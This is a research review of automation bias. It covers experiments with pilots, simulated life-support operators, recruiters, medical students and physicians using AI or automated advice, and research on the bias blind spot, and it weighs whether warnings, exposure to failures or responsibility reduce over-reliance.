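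The UK's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) had identified a similar problem in a 2004 paper on flight crews' reliance on automation. It concluded that pilots lack the right type of knowledge to control the flight path through the automation in both normal and abnormal situations. Part of the evidence came from reports of incidents in which crews misjudged what was happening and responded badly. For example, some crews disconnected the autopilot after the aircraft exceeded its speed limit in turbulence, then departed from their assigned altitude while flying by hand. The CAA thought these crews could have avoided flying manually, and so kept control of their altitude, if they had understood the automation better.

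Those crews made the opposite mistake to Mosier's pilots. They took over from automation that they would have done better to leave on, which is similar to rejecting correct advice. A briefing that warns only of over-reliance could make this mistake more common.

Knowing how the automation worked would have helped the crews in turbulence, who did not understand what their autopilot was doing. It is less clear what this knowledge would have added for the pilots who received the false fire warning. They knew that the warning could be wrong and which indicators would confirm it, and someone had reminded them shortly before take-off. Most of them had probably never seen an EICAS report a fire that did not exist, and a list of indicators or a lecture on over-reliance does not give a pilot that experience.

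## Being told that an aid can fail compared with seeing it fail

Researchers at the Berlin Institute of Technology tested whether people check an aid more carefully after seeing it make a mistake. They told every participant that the aid could fail, and some also saw it fail before the failures that the researchers scored. A computer logged what each participant looked at, so the researchers could measure verification directly, which Skitka's counts of button presses did not allow.

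### A simulated life-support system

AutoCAMS simulates the air supply of a spacecraft cabin, where five subsystems keep oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity within range. When something breaks, such as a valve or a sensor, a master alarm comes on and an aid displays a diagnosis. The operator chooses a repair, which takes 60 seconds. If the repair is wrong, the alarm stays red, so an operator who follows a wrong diagnosis soon finds out. People who review loan or job applications rarely get such a signal.

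Operators can test the diagnosis themselves, because each fault has its own pattern of tank levels and flow rates. Each reading stays hidden until the operator clicks on it, and then appears for ten seconds. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, worked out which readings an operator needs to confirm each diagnosis beyond doubt. They then counted how many of these the operator opened between the alarm and the first repair order. An operator who opens three of four needed readings scores 75%. For the most complex faults, the operator must also intervene in the system twice to tell two possible causes apart.

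The participants were engineering students. Like Skitka's students, they had other work to do at the same time, recording the carbon dioxide level every minute and clicking on an icon whenever it appeared. But they had also spent about four hours learning to diagnose the faults without any aid.

The experimenters warned students that the aid was highly but not perfectly reliable. They also told students always to cross-check a diagnosis before confirming it, as *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey) reports for one experiment. Every group received a warning, so the experiments cannot show how much the warning itself achieved.

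### Practice with wrong diagnoses

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey made the first comparison, with 24 people. One group trained with a diagnostic aid that was always right, and the other with one that was sometimes wrong. According to a summary in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, the group that had seen errors checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly in the later test. Seeing errors made incomplete checking less common but did not eliminate it.

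The experiment by Manzey and colleagues is good evidence that exposure increases checking, but it could hardly have shown that exposure prevents errors. They report that 21% of the participants, or five people, followed a wrong diagnosis in the test. If the two groups were equal in size, only a split of five to none would have been statistically significant.

While the aid reported no fault, the exposed group looked at the readings no more often than the others did. This exploratory finding suggested that people learn to distrust only the function they have seen fail.

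### Practice with missed alarms

Bahner and colleagues tested this idea by reversing the type of failure. They recruited 24 students and excluded one who did not follow the procedure. The researchers told all of them that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check the system. For about half, the aid also failed to announce two of the ten faults in training. These students wrote down every fault they noticed, and the experimenter told them after each 20-minute unit how well they had done. They needed this feedback because people learn nothing from a missed alarm if they never find out about the fault.

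The test lasted 100 minutes and included 14 faults. The aid failed to announce the tenth and thirteenth faults and misdiagnosed the last.

| | Warning only | Warning and missed alarms in training |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute while the aid reported no fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Students who missed the first unannounced fault | 80% | 18% |
| Students who missed the second unannounced fault | 22% | 18% |

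The percentages for the first unannounced fault fit 8 of 10 students in one group and 2 of 11 in the other. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. The result is notable because neither Skitka nor Mosier had found that a briefing reduced omission errors.

By the second unannounced fault, the students who had only heard the warning were doing almost as well as those who had seen the aid fail in training. They seem to have learned roughly the same lesson from one missed alarm during the test. But most of them had to miss a fault to learn it, and in a hospital that could harm a patient.

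The exposed students may have been responding to what they learned about the aid's failure rate rather than to the experience of seeing it fail. They had seen it miss two faults in ten, while the others had seen it catch all ten, so the exposed students had better reason to keep watch. A third group, told that the aid would miss about one fault in five, would have shown whether seeing a failure adds anything to knowing how often failures happen.

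Exposure to missed alarms did nothing detectable for the checking of diagnoses. Students opened on average 60% of the relevant readings before they accepted a diagnosis, with no difference between the groups. When the wrong diagnosis came, 74% followed it, or 17 of the 23, again spread almost equally over the groups. (Manzey and colleagues later give 75%, which would be 18 of the original 24.)

The experiment had only about a dozen students in each group, so, like Mosier's study of crews, it would reliably have detected only a very large effect. But the evidence for a narrow lesson is stronger than the small groups suggest, because the two experiments had opposite results. Seeing wrong diagnoses in training made people better at checking diagnoses but not at watching for unannounced faults, while missed alarms had the reverse effect. Bahner and colleagues acknowledge that Muir and Moray found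 in 1996 that distrust spreads from one function of a system to another.

Individual students showed the same separation. Those who caught the wrong diagnosis had opened 89% of the relevant readings for the first nine faults, compared with 49% for those who followed it. But students who made a commission error were no more likely to have made an omission error, and they had watched the system just as closely while the aid was silent. Mosier's crews had seemed to differ in how careful they were overall, whereas a student using AutoCAMS could be careful in monitoring the system but careless in checking the aid's diagnoses, or the reverse.

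Trainers therefore need to stage every kind of failure that matters. An insurance clerk who has seen the software wrongly recommend refusing a claim may read its recommendations more critically but still never check the claims it did not flag. Bahner's group recommends that training cover each function of an aid and the ways it can fail. They also see one advantage in such narrow distrust, because people who distrust only the unreliable part of an aid can keep using the rest.

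### Not looking, discounting, and looking without taking in

In Skitka's definition, people make a commission error either because they don't look at contradicting information or because they discount what they see. Manzey and colleagues added a third cause, which is that people look at the information but fail to take it in. The driver who enters a one-way street may have looked at the no-entry sign without registering it.

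Their first experiment pointed to this by accident. Fourteen students diagnosed faults on their own, and 42 worked with one of three versions of the aid, which differed in how much of the repair they planned or carried out. The aid was right about 18 faults in a row and then gave a wrong diagnosis. Of the 42 students, 18 followed it, with no significant difference between the versions. The fault was not especially hard, since 13 of the 14 students without an aid identified it correctly. (On the other faults in that period, students with the aid were right almost every time, and those without it 91% of the time.)

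Neglect of checking explained fewer of these errors than the researchers had expected. Students with the aid opened on average 93.5% of the needed readings, and this share did not fall over two hours. They saved effort by dropping readings that were useful but not essential. The share did depend on how laborious the check was: it was 97.6% for faults that needed two readings and 91.1% for those that also needed interventions. (The 60% in the missed-alarm experiment is not comparable, because it counts all relevant readings, including those that a full check could do without.)

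Of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, only 7 had skipped a needed reading. The other 11 had opened every reading that contradicted the aid. Students who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had on earlier faults, but those who followed the wrong diagnosis spent no longer than usual. They probably didn't notice the contradiction, because if they had noticed it and decided to trust the aid anyway, they would likely have hesitated.

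In a second experiment, with 88 students, the researchers stopped the simulation as soon as a student had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis from the aid. They then asked the student which readings they had opened and what these had shown. Eleven students had accepted the wrong diagnosis.

| | Followed the wrong diagnosis | Left out a needed reading | Opened every needed reading |
|---|---|---|---|
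| Missed-alarm experiment | 17 of 23 | about 80% | about 20% |
| Manzey's first experiment | 18 of 42 | 7 | 11 |
| Manzey's second experiment | 11 of 88 | 6 | 5 |

Four of the five students in the last cell could not correctly report what they had seen. Three of them said that the nitrogen flow had been normal, as the wrong diagnosis implied, although the reading they had opened was much lower. Generally poor memory is unlikely to explain this, because only 4 of the 77 students who rejected the wrong diagnosis had similar gaps.

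These false memories resemble those of Mosier's pilots after the false fire warning. Manzey's students answered immediately, so they had less time than the pilots to reconstruct events, but they had already accepted the diagnosis and may have inferred the normal flow from it. The unchanged viewing times in the first experiment make it more likely that these students never took in the reading.

Only one of the 11 students knew what the readings showed and still followed the aid, and he could give no clear reason. That agrees with Skitka's written studies, which found no general preference for the computer. People may discount contrary evidence more often in other settings. In AutoCAMS the readings clearly contradicted a wrong diagnosis, but a doctor or a recruiter often has ambiguous evidence, which is easier to explain away.

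These results show that an order to verify can get people to open the readings but does not make them think about what they see. In Manzey's first experiment, most students opened nearly all of the readings. Logging which pages people open has the same limit, since an auditor with such a log would have found nothing wrong with 11 of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis.

### After an early failure

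The second experiment also tested how long the effect of a failure lasts. During practice, the aid had been right every time. Half of the students then received a wrong diagnosis at the start of the main session. After that, the aid gave either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before the wrong one that ended the session.

| Correct diagnoses before the final wrong one | Followed it, no earlier failure | Followed it after an earlier failure |
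|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Both lengths together | 9 of 44 (20%) | 2 of 44 (5%) |

Commission errors fell by more than three quarters after a single early failure of the aid. Manzey and colleagues report that a difference this large would arise by chance less than 3% of the time. Fisher's exact test, which is more reliable with so few errors, gives about 5%, so the evidence is moderate.

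Nearly all of the benefit appears in the short sessions. The gap narrows in the long sessions mainly because students *without* an earlier failure made fewer errors there, three instead of six, and differences of two or three people in groups of 22 can easily be chance. The protection may wear off, but the table is not enough to show this.

The effect of seeing an early failure appears to have lasted. Over the two hours of the long sessions, students who had seen one opened 97.4% of the readings they needed, compared with 92.0% for the others, and neither group's share declined significantly. The extra checking did not take measurably more time.

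Students rated their trust in the aid on a ten-point scale. Their ratings fell sharply after the early failure and were still low after five correct diagnoses. They recovered slowly over the next ten, but never reached the level of the group that had seen no failure. Checking stayed high while trust recovered, so a manager who judged by the trust ratings would have wrongly concluded that the failure's effect on checking was fading.

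Manzey's group had expected two feedback loops. In one, each correct diagnosis by the aid raises trust, so people check less, and when nothing goes wrong they check even less. In the other, a failure lowers trust and makes people check more, and this effect is stronger. The trust ratings fitted this prediction well. Checking fitted it only in part, since an early failure increased it but a run of correct diagnoses did not noticeably reduce it. The researchers point out that such effects take months or years to develop at work, so a two-hour session may be too short to reveal them.

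*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review that Manzey co-wrote, states that simple practice cannot overcome complacency. The AutoCAMS results fit this claim if simple practice means working with an aid that never fails, as most of these students did in training. By 2012, Manzey and his co-authors had described direct experience of failures as a possible countermeasure to automation bias.

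All of this evidence comes from engineering students using one simulation in one laboratory. Reichenbach and colleagues describe the same 88 students as Manzey's second experiment, so their paper is not a replication. Results also varied widely. Among students who had never seen the aid give a wrong diagnosis, 74% followed the first wrong diagnosis in the missed-alarm experiment, compared with 43% in Manzey's first experiment and 20% in his second. These gaps are larger than most effects of training in this field and are not explained in the reports. Selection may have contributed, because students entered Manzey's second experiment only after passing a 45-minute test of diagnosing faults by hand. People who cannot judge a case without the aid may learn from seeing it fail that they should check it, but still be unable to recognise its next wrong answer.

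Seeing an aid fail could also make people reject good advice. The sharp fall in trust is a reason to expect this, but neither Bahner's nor Manzey's group reports how often students who had seen failures overruled a correct diagnosis. AutoCAMS would be poorly suited to studying the problem, because a full check settles whether the aid is right. Still, even a few such mistakes could cancel the benefit of seeing failures. In the long sessions without an early failure, one diagnosis in 21 was wrong. Across the 88 students, seeing failures helped people catch 16 percentage points more of the wrong diagnoses. At those rates, it reduces the total number of wrong decisions only if people wrongly reject fewer than about one additional correct diagnosis in 125.

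## Tests with AI recommendations in hiring and medicine

Recruiters and physicians rarely have evidence as clear as the AutoCAMS readings. Most experiments on AI recommendations in these fields gave every participant the same instruction, so they measure how many errors remain after that instruction. A hiring experiment at the University of Graz is more informative because it randomly assigned participants to different instructions.

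### An applicant dashboard with planted errors

In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) asked 93 people to imagine that they worked in human resources. Nine in ten were full-time students, mostly of psychology, and only ten had any experience in human resources. Each participant selected applicants for two jobs, first head of a marketing department and then branch manager of a psychosocial facility. For each job, they had up to ten minutes to choose and rank five of ten applicants, using a printed job description and a dashboard that rated the applicants.

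The dashboard's opening page showed all ten ratings with a few keywords from each CV. From there, participants could open a background page for each applicant, then detail pages on education, abilities and personality, and then a transcript of the applicant answering a chatbot's questions about personality. For each post, the dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated one whose academic title, *Magister*, it did not recognise. Participants could find these errors only on the background and detail pages.

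The three groups read different instructions:

- The control group read only how the dashboard's pages worked.
- The error-notice group also read that an AI system had extracted the applicants' information and that an algorithm had compared it with the job requirements. The text added that similar systems had made errors in earlier studies, so it was essential to check all relevant information before deciding.
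- The responsibility group read the control text and a passage on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, which gives applicants a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing. The text told participants that they were obliged to verify the dashboard's assessment, that they were responsible for the decision and that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning.

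Both of the longer texts include an instruction to verify, but neither mentions automation bias. One supports the instruction with a reliability notice, the other with a legal duty and the prospect of having to explain oneself. The control text doesn't mention AI, so any extra checking in the error-notice group might also come from learning that an algorithm produced the ratings.

### More checking, but no clear gain in selections

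The dashboard software logged time, clicks and pages visited. The table gives some of the averages.

| | Control | Error notice | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detail pages visited, marketing post | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Detail pages visited, facility post | 8.4 | 14.8 | 9.9 |
| Transcript pages visited, marketing post | 1.4 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| Transcript pages visited, facility post | 1.2 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
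| Suitable applicants chosen (of 5), marketing post | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Suitable applicants chosen (of 5), facility post | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |
| Participants' rating of their own decisions (1 to 5) | 3.72 | 4.26 | 4.16 |

The error notice led participants to check more. For the marketing post, those who had read the notice visited nearly twice as many detail pages as the control group, a statistically significant difference. For the facility post, the difference in detail pages was almost as large but not significant. The only significant differences for that post were in the use of the chatbot transcripts, where nobody could have found the planted errors.

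This evidence is only moderate. Kupfer's group compared nine indicators for each post, and 4 of the 18 comparisons were significant, each by a small margin. Three of those four measure the same visits to the transcripts. In the published table, the error-notice group spent 121 seconds on the marketing applicants' background pages and the control group spent 234, a large difference in the opposite direction. That may be a misprint, but it conflicts with the statement that all indicators tended to favour the error notice.

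The responsibility text had no detectable effect on checking, although participants were told that they were obliged to verify. In the questionnaire afterwards, this group agreed more than the control group that they had checked the dashboard because they felt responsible (3.50 against 2.64 on a five-point scale), but the logs show little difference in how much the two groups checked. Kupfer and colleagues suggest that all participants may have felt responsible anyway, since people in experiments expect to be evaluated. It is too early to conclude that a reliability notice works better than an appeal to responsibility. The groups given these two texts differed by 4.7 detail pages for the marketing post, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about 8% of the time.

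Participants who visited more detail pages tended to choose more of the suitable applicants, with a correlation of 0.49 for the marketing post and 0.34 for the facility post. But participants decided for themselves how much to check, and a careful or able person may both read more pages and judge applicants better. Kupfer's group found no significant difference in the number of suitable applicants chosen in the randomised comparison, which avoids this problem.

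The experiment was too small to show that the extra checking was useless. For the marketing post, the error notice raised visits to detail pages by 0.67 standard deviations. If the correlation of 0.49 were entirely causal, selections would improve by 0.67 × 0.49 = 0.33 standard deviations, or about a quarter of an applicant. The observed difference was 0.29 of an applicant, but with around 30 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only a difference of more than half an applicant. For the facility post, however, the error-notice group did slightly worse than the control group. The task also left little room for improvement, because the control group already chose more than four of the five suitable applicants.

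The error notice significantly raised participants' ratings of their own decisions. Two of the four questions behind this rating asked whether they had considered all the information and whether they had accepted the assessments unchecked, so the rating partly reflects effort. Still, a notice that raises confidence without improving selections could make a recruiter harder to correct. Kupfer's abstract recommends informing decision makers about system errors to reduce automation bias and improve decision quality. The results so far give some support for reduced automation bias but none for better decisions.

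### Drug alerts that students had been told to double-check

Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, tested 120 medical students in the last two years of their degree. The students used a simulated hospital system to prescribe listed medicines for nine patients. Each list contained one medicine that was dangerous for that patient. Prescribing one of these nine medicines could have been lethal, and a pharmacist independently classed five of the other errors as serious.

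For three of the patients, the system issued no alerts. For another three, it correctly warned about the dangerous medicine. For the remaining three, it failed to flag the dangerous medicine and issued a false alert about a safe one. All the students were told that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and that they should always double-check them in the built-in drug reference and follow the reference if the two disagreed.

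| | No alerts | Correct alerts | Wrong alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed to catch the dangerous medicine | 49% | 8% | 78% |
| Left out a safe medicine | 7% | 5% | 64% |

These are very high error rates for people who had just received a reliability notice, an order to verify and a trustworthy source to verify against. Unlike Skitka's students, they had no joystick task to do at the same time. Some prescriptions came with a brief interruption and some with a longer patient history, but neither detectably changed automation bias. Automation bias can therefore occur without competing tasks, though they may make it worse.

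Caution may partly explain the 64%. A student who is unsure about an alert may think it safer to leave a medicine out, and the experimenters had told students to deal with any error by not prescribing. Caution is a weaker explanation for the 78%, because the system had given no signal.

Some students also distrusted correct alerts and prescribed the dangerous medicine anyway, often because the patient was already taking it regularly. Students made 0.57 of these errors per patient without alerts, 0.14 with correct alerts and 1.42 with wrong ones (see table). Correct alerts prevented 0.43 errors per patient and wrong alerts added 0.85, about twice as many. As a rough estimate, if every error counts the same, the alerts help overall as long as they are wrong for fewer than about one patient in three. An instruction that made students ignore alerts in general would lose much of the benefit of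 correct ones.

Lyell and colleagues did not vary the instruction in their own experiment. They regard verification as the key to avoiding automation bias, but conclude from earlier research that interventions against the bias, including those aimed at verification, have had little success.

### The evidence behind "little success"

Five studies support that judgement. They used flight, process-control and monitoring tasks, and none of them warned or instructed clinicians. For interventions aimed at verification, Lyell's group cites Bahner's experiment with failure exposure and Mosier's test of a briefing and a prompt for pilots. For interventions in general, the group cites Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's study of accountability, Bagheri and Jamieson's study of how an aid's reliability in different contexts affects the detection of its failures, and Singh, Tiwari and Singh's study of performance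 feedback.

Several of these results were more favourable than the phrase implies. Bahner's participants checked diagnoses more thoroughly after being exposed to failures, and Mosier's experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect of the briefing. Kupfer's paper presents the accountability study as a success, reporting that people verified more and made better decisions when they were made responsible for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Lyell's reference list also omits Skitka's crew experiment with students, the most favourable test of a bias briefing.

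In 2017, almost no evidence supported the claim of "little success" in medicine, because none of the cited studies had tested these instructions on physicians, nurses or pharmacists.

### Wrong advice from a language model to trained physicians

To test for automation bias, researchers in Pakistan recruited 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI (Qazi and colleagues, 2025, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). The course covered what large language models (the type of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) can do, how to write prompts for them and how to evaluate their output critically. The trial's registration, as listed in Decentrialz's *Automation Bias in Physician LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, required at least ten hours of training, with hands-on practice in prompting and evaluating content.

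This training was far longer than the briefings given to pilots and students, but most of it was about the machine. The part on critical evaluation came closest to an instruction to check the machine's advice. The trial's abstract does not mention any teaching about automation bias.

The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional resources, and about 70% consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Half received unaltered recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Three physicians who did not know which group an answer came from scored the reasoning, including the alternative diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them and the proposed next steps.

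| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points lower (95% range 8.3 to 19.7) |
| Correct leading diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points lower (95% range 10.0 to 26.6) |

The loss in the altered cases was probably larger than these averages suggest. If the physicians did equally well on the three cases with sound advice, the whole difference came from the other three, where their reasoning scores would have been about 28 points lower.

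Physicians in the trial still made errors after training, but all the participants were trained, so the trial can't show whether training had an effect. Untrained physicians might also have lost 14 points, or they might have lost 30. Sánchez (2026) makes the same objection in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, and treats the result as a signal that needs further testing.

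Qazi's trial also had no group of physicians working without ChatGPT. The control group's advice was sound, so the 14-point loss combines the harm from wrong advice with the missed benefit of right advice. In Lyell's experiment, which included patients without alerts, students missed 8% of the dangerous medicines with correct alerts and 78% with wrong ones. Well over half of that gap came from the help that correct alerts gave. The share in Qazi's trial may be different, but it is unlikely to be zero.

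Clinical experience seems to give partial protection. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong rather than right, correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust in the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong, far more than in clinical use. Even the most experienced readers lost almost half of their accuracy, so expertise in the task does not remove the need for safeguards.

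### No randomised test of a bias briefing

No published trial from 2025 or 2026 appears to have randomly assigned a briefing on automation bias itself to clinicians, annotators or people who approve the actions of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf). Researchers have tested related interventions instead.

The simplest intervention is a general notice. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed 18 studies of how people respond to AI output that may be wrong. None of them varied what participants learned about automation bias. In one by Kıyak and colleagues, medical students used ChatGPT for diagnosis with or without the standard warning that it can make mistakes, and the warning did not change how they took its advice. In another by Spearing and colleagues, interventions that drew attention to sources made people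 more sceptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of particular false claims.

Blanchard and colleagues conclude that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects, and that information about where a system tends to fail looks more promising. They cite an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues in which descriptions of a system's typical failures helped people detect errors in three kinds of task. These descriptions are a more specific form of reliability notice and, unlike general warnings, can help people decide what to check first. For example, someone who knows that a system often misreads foreign degrees can start with the applicants who have them.

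Qazi's group tested more specific cues in a second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026). Seventy-two physicians trained in AI diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained deliberate errors in three cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating from three other language models, shown with a coloured traffic light. Physicians with these cues scored 7.6 points higher (95% range 1.4 to 13.9).

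This randomised trial found an improvement in the quality of decisions, which Kupfer's experiment did not. But the trial did not separate the effects of the benchmark figure and the traffic light. The higher score also does not prove that the physicians verified more. The light gave them new information about each recommendation, so a physician could have scored higher by relying on this second automated cue instead of the recommendation, without consulting any other evidence.

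Teachers are also introducing this instruction before its effect is well established. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot exercise in which second-year medical students attend a lecture on AI's capabilities and limitations and then use a chatbot in a diagnostic exercise. To measure the lecture's effect, the teachers would have to give it to some students only after the exercise.

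The size of such a trial would depend heavily on how often people follow wrong advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in images, first alone and then with AI. They abandoned a correct first judgement for wrong advice at a rate of about 7%. If a briefing reduced such errors by a third, as one did among Skitka's students, the rate would fall to 4.7%. A trial would need about 1,600 decisions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that fall, but only about 80 if the rate started at 64%, as in Lyell's experiment. Both figures treat decisions as independent, so a trial in which each person makes many decisions would need more. Researchers therefore have a practical reason to plant many errors and choose difficult tasks, even though this makes the results less applicable to ordinary work.

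### When correcting the AI takes extra work

Some reviewers who reject a wrong suggestion must also supply the right answer or justify their disagreement. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested how this extra work affected 2,784 online workers in the United States. The workers did an annotation task, which involves labelling or extracting data, often to train AI systems. Each worker saw ten tables from company reports, each with a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and had to say whether the figure was correct. (Scope 3 covers indirect emissions along a company's supply chain.) The researchers wrote the suggestions themselves so that they could control the errors.

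Half of the workers only had to mark a wrong figure as incorrect, while the other half also had to enter the right one. The researchers scored the last seven tables, four of which had a wrong suggestion. Workers who had to enter corrections rejected fewer suggestions and accepted more of the wrong ones.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites this result as evidence that mental shortcuts contribute to automation bias. Its summary is correct but omits that the extra work also made people reject fewer *correct* suggestions. Overall accuracy was 68% with the extra work and 66% without, and Beck and colleagues found no difference after accounting for the workers' characteristics.

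Accuracy held steady with four in seven suggestions wrong, so needless rejections must have fallen by more percentage points than missed errors rose. In most offices a much smaller share of the advice is wrong, so the same change in behaviour would improve overall accuracy. But an employer who wants reviewers to catch as many errors as possible should make rejection easy, and Beck's group suggests having some people judge the suggestions and others correct them. The researchers did not warn participants about the bias, so the experiment doesn't show how the effort of checking affects people who already know about it.

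A bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers did not raise accuracy. Whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong also made no difference, although one early failure had a lasting effect in Manzey's experiment. Many of the online workers may not have realised that these suggestions were wrong, whereas Manzey's students had trained for hours and could recognise a wrong diagnosis.

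Attitudes towards AI did predict performance among the workers who had completed a survey a week earlier. Those with a less favourable view of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, though they also rejected more correct suggestions. The researchers measured these attitudes but did not change them, so the result does not show that training people to be more sceptical would improve their performance. Sceptical workers may differ in other ways that help them find errors.

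Workers' knowledge of the task also limited which errors they caught. They corrected 82% of suggestions with a spelling error, such as two confused digits, and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category. When they had to apply the reporting rules to see the error, they corrected only 31%. In one table the suggestion was right, but only 21% of workers accepted it, because judging it required knowing the difference between two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity. A warning to check the AI would not have given workers this knowledge.

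## Why people who learn about a bias think it applies to others

A briefing on automation bias works only if reviewers who hear that people over-rely on automated advice conclude that they do so themselves. People often don't draw that conclusion about other biases. Psychologists call this the bias blind spot, the tendency to see bias in others more readily than in oneself.

### How people rated themselves and others

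The term "bias blind spot" comes from *The Bias Blind Spot* (Pronin, Lin and Ross, 2002). In that study, 24 Stanford students read descriptions of eight well-documented biases, such as taking credit for success while blaming failure on circumstances. The descriptions used neutral words like "tendency". The students rated, on a scale from 1 to 9, how strongly they and the average American showed each bias. They gave themselves an average of 5.31 and the average American 6.75.

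Students at a selective university might be right to think that they reason better than most Americans, so the researchers asked 30 students in the next year's class to compare themselves with their classmates. The gap shrank but did not disappear. The students rated themselves 5.05 and their classmates 5.85 on a scale whose midpoint, 5, meant "somewhat", so they accepted that they had the biases but thought that their classmates had them more.

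The second survey also covered three failings that people usually notice in themselves: procrastination, fear of public speaking and the planning fallacy, which is underestimating how long a task will take. The students rated themselves slightly worse than their classmates on these (5.68 against 5.05), though the difference could be due to chance. If vanity alone caused the blind spot, they should have rated themselves better than their classmates on these failings too.

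A third survey, of 76 travellers at San Francisco airport, tested this idea with more biases. The travellers thought themselves less prone than other travellers to biases that people rarely notice in themselves, and equally prone to those that people do notice. But most of the unnoticed biases were the more embarrassing ones. The gap between how prone travellers thought they and others were correlated more strongly with how badly a bias reflects on a person (0.70) than with how hard it is to notice (0.42). The results therefore don't show whether the travellers failed to see their biases or were reluctant to admit them. Pronin and her co-authors think that each reinforces the other.

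### Reading about a bias just after showing it

Another of their experiments was more like a briefing. Ninety-one students compared themselves with other Stanford students on six traits, such as dependability and selfishness, and 79 of them rated themselves better than average overall. They then read that 70–80% of people rate themselves this way, and indicated how they thought the most accurate measures available would rate them.

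| Accurate measures would rate me | Share of the 79 students |
|---|---|
| Less favourably than I rated myself | 24% |
| About the same | 63% |
| More favourably | 13% |

Only 19 of the 79 students admitted they had overrated themselves. Some of the other 60 may have been right, because about half of all students are above the median. Pronin and colleagues calculate that at most 46 of the 79 could have been right, so at least 14 students denied a bias they had just shown and read about. The experiment had no group that answered without reading the description, so it doesn't show how many students the description persuaded.

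In a further experiment, 20 pairs of students took a supposed test of social intelligence. The researchers randomly gave one student in each pair a high score and the other a low one, and asked both how valid the test was. In 15 pairs, the student with the high score rated the test as more valid than their partner did. All the students then read about people's tendency to believe in tests they do well on. The students in those 15 pairs thought the score had influenced their partner's opinion of the test (4.30 on a seven-point scale) more than their own (3.57).

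Almost all of this gap came from the students with high scores, who rated their partner's bias at 5.00 and their own at 3.67. Students with low scores gave nearly equal ratings, 3.60 for their partner and 3.40 for themselves. Every student judged a partner who had the opposite result and usually the opposite opinion. Two reviewers who accept the same wrong recommendation have no such disagreement, so neither has an obvious reason to suspect the other of bias.

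### Looking inward for something that leaves no trace

In *The Introspection Illusion* (2009), a chapter in *Advances in Experimental Social Psychology*, Emily Pronin gives a four-step explanation of the blind spot, based on the evidence people use to judge bias.

1. Something influences a person's judgement without her being aware of it.
2. When she wonders whether she was biased, she examines her own thoughts, feelings and intentions.
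3. She finds no trace of the influence, and she may find a sincere intention to be fair. She takes this as evidence that she was unbiased.
4. She can't examine a colleague's thoughts in the same way, so she judges him by what he does, and his behaviour often does show the bias.

One experiment changed how people explained the feelings they noticed when they looked inward. Students at a selective American university read about a supposed plan to deduct 20% from the admission scores of applicants from the north-eastern United States. The experimenter told some students from that region that the questionnaire's purple paper annoyed people. These students rated themselves as less biased about the plan than those who had no other explanation for their irritation. The difference only just reached statistical significance, but it fits the account well, because the remark about the paper changed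 only how the students explained their irritation. Accepting a computer's recommendation probably causes no comparable feeling, so a reviewer would have even less sign of bias to notice.

In *Valuing thoughts, ignoring behavior*, Pronin and Kugler (2007) directly compared how people judge themselves and others. In one experiment, described in Pronin's chapter, they told all the test-takers that they had done badly on the social intelligence test. Observers attributed more bias to test-takers who criticised the test more harshly (a correlation of 0.48), but the test-takers' ratings of their own bias were only weakly related to how harsh they had been (0.17). An experiment on rating one's own traits gave a similar pattern, with correlations of 0.34 and 0.09. Only about 30 people rated themselves in each experiment, so the gaps between these correlations are uncertain, although both are in the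 expected direction.

Observers who heard recordings of the test-takers thinking aloud saw as much bias as observers who heard nothing. Distrust of the recordings probably doesn't explain this, because when the researchers asked new groups of observers, most thought the test-takers' accounts were genuine. Access to their own thoughts therefore explains only part of why people see less bias in themselves. They also treat their own thoughts as better evidence than other people's.

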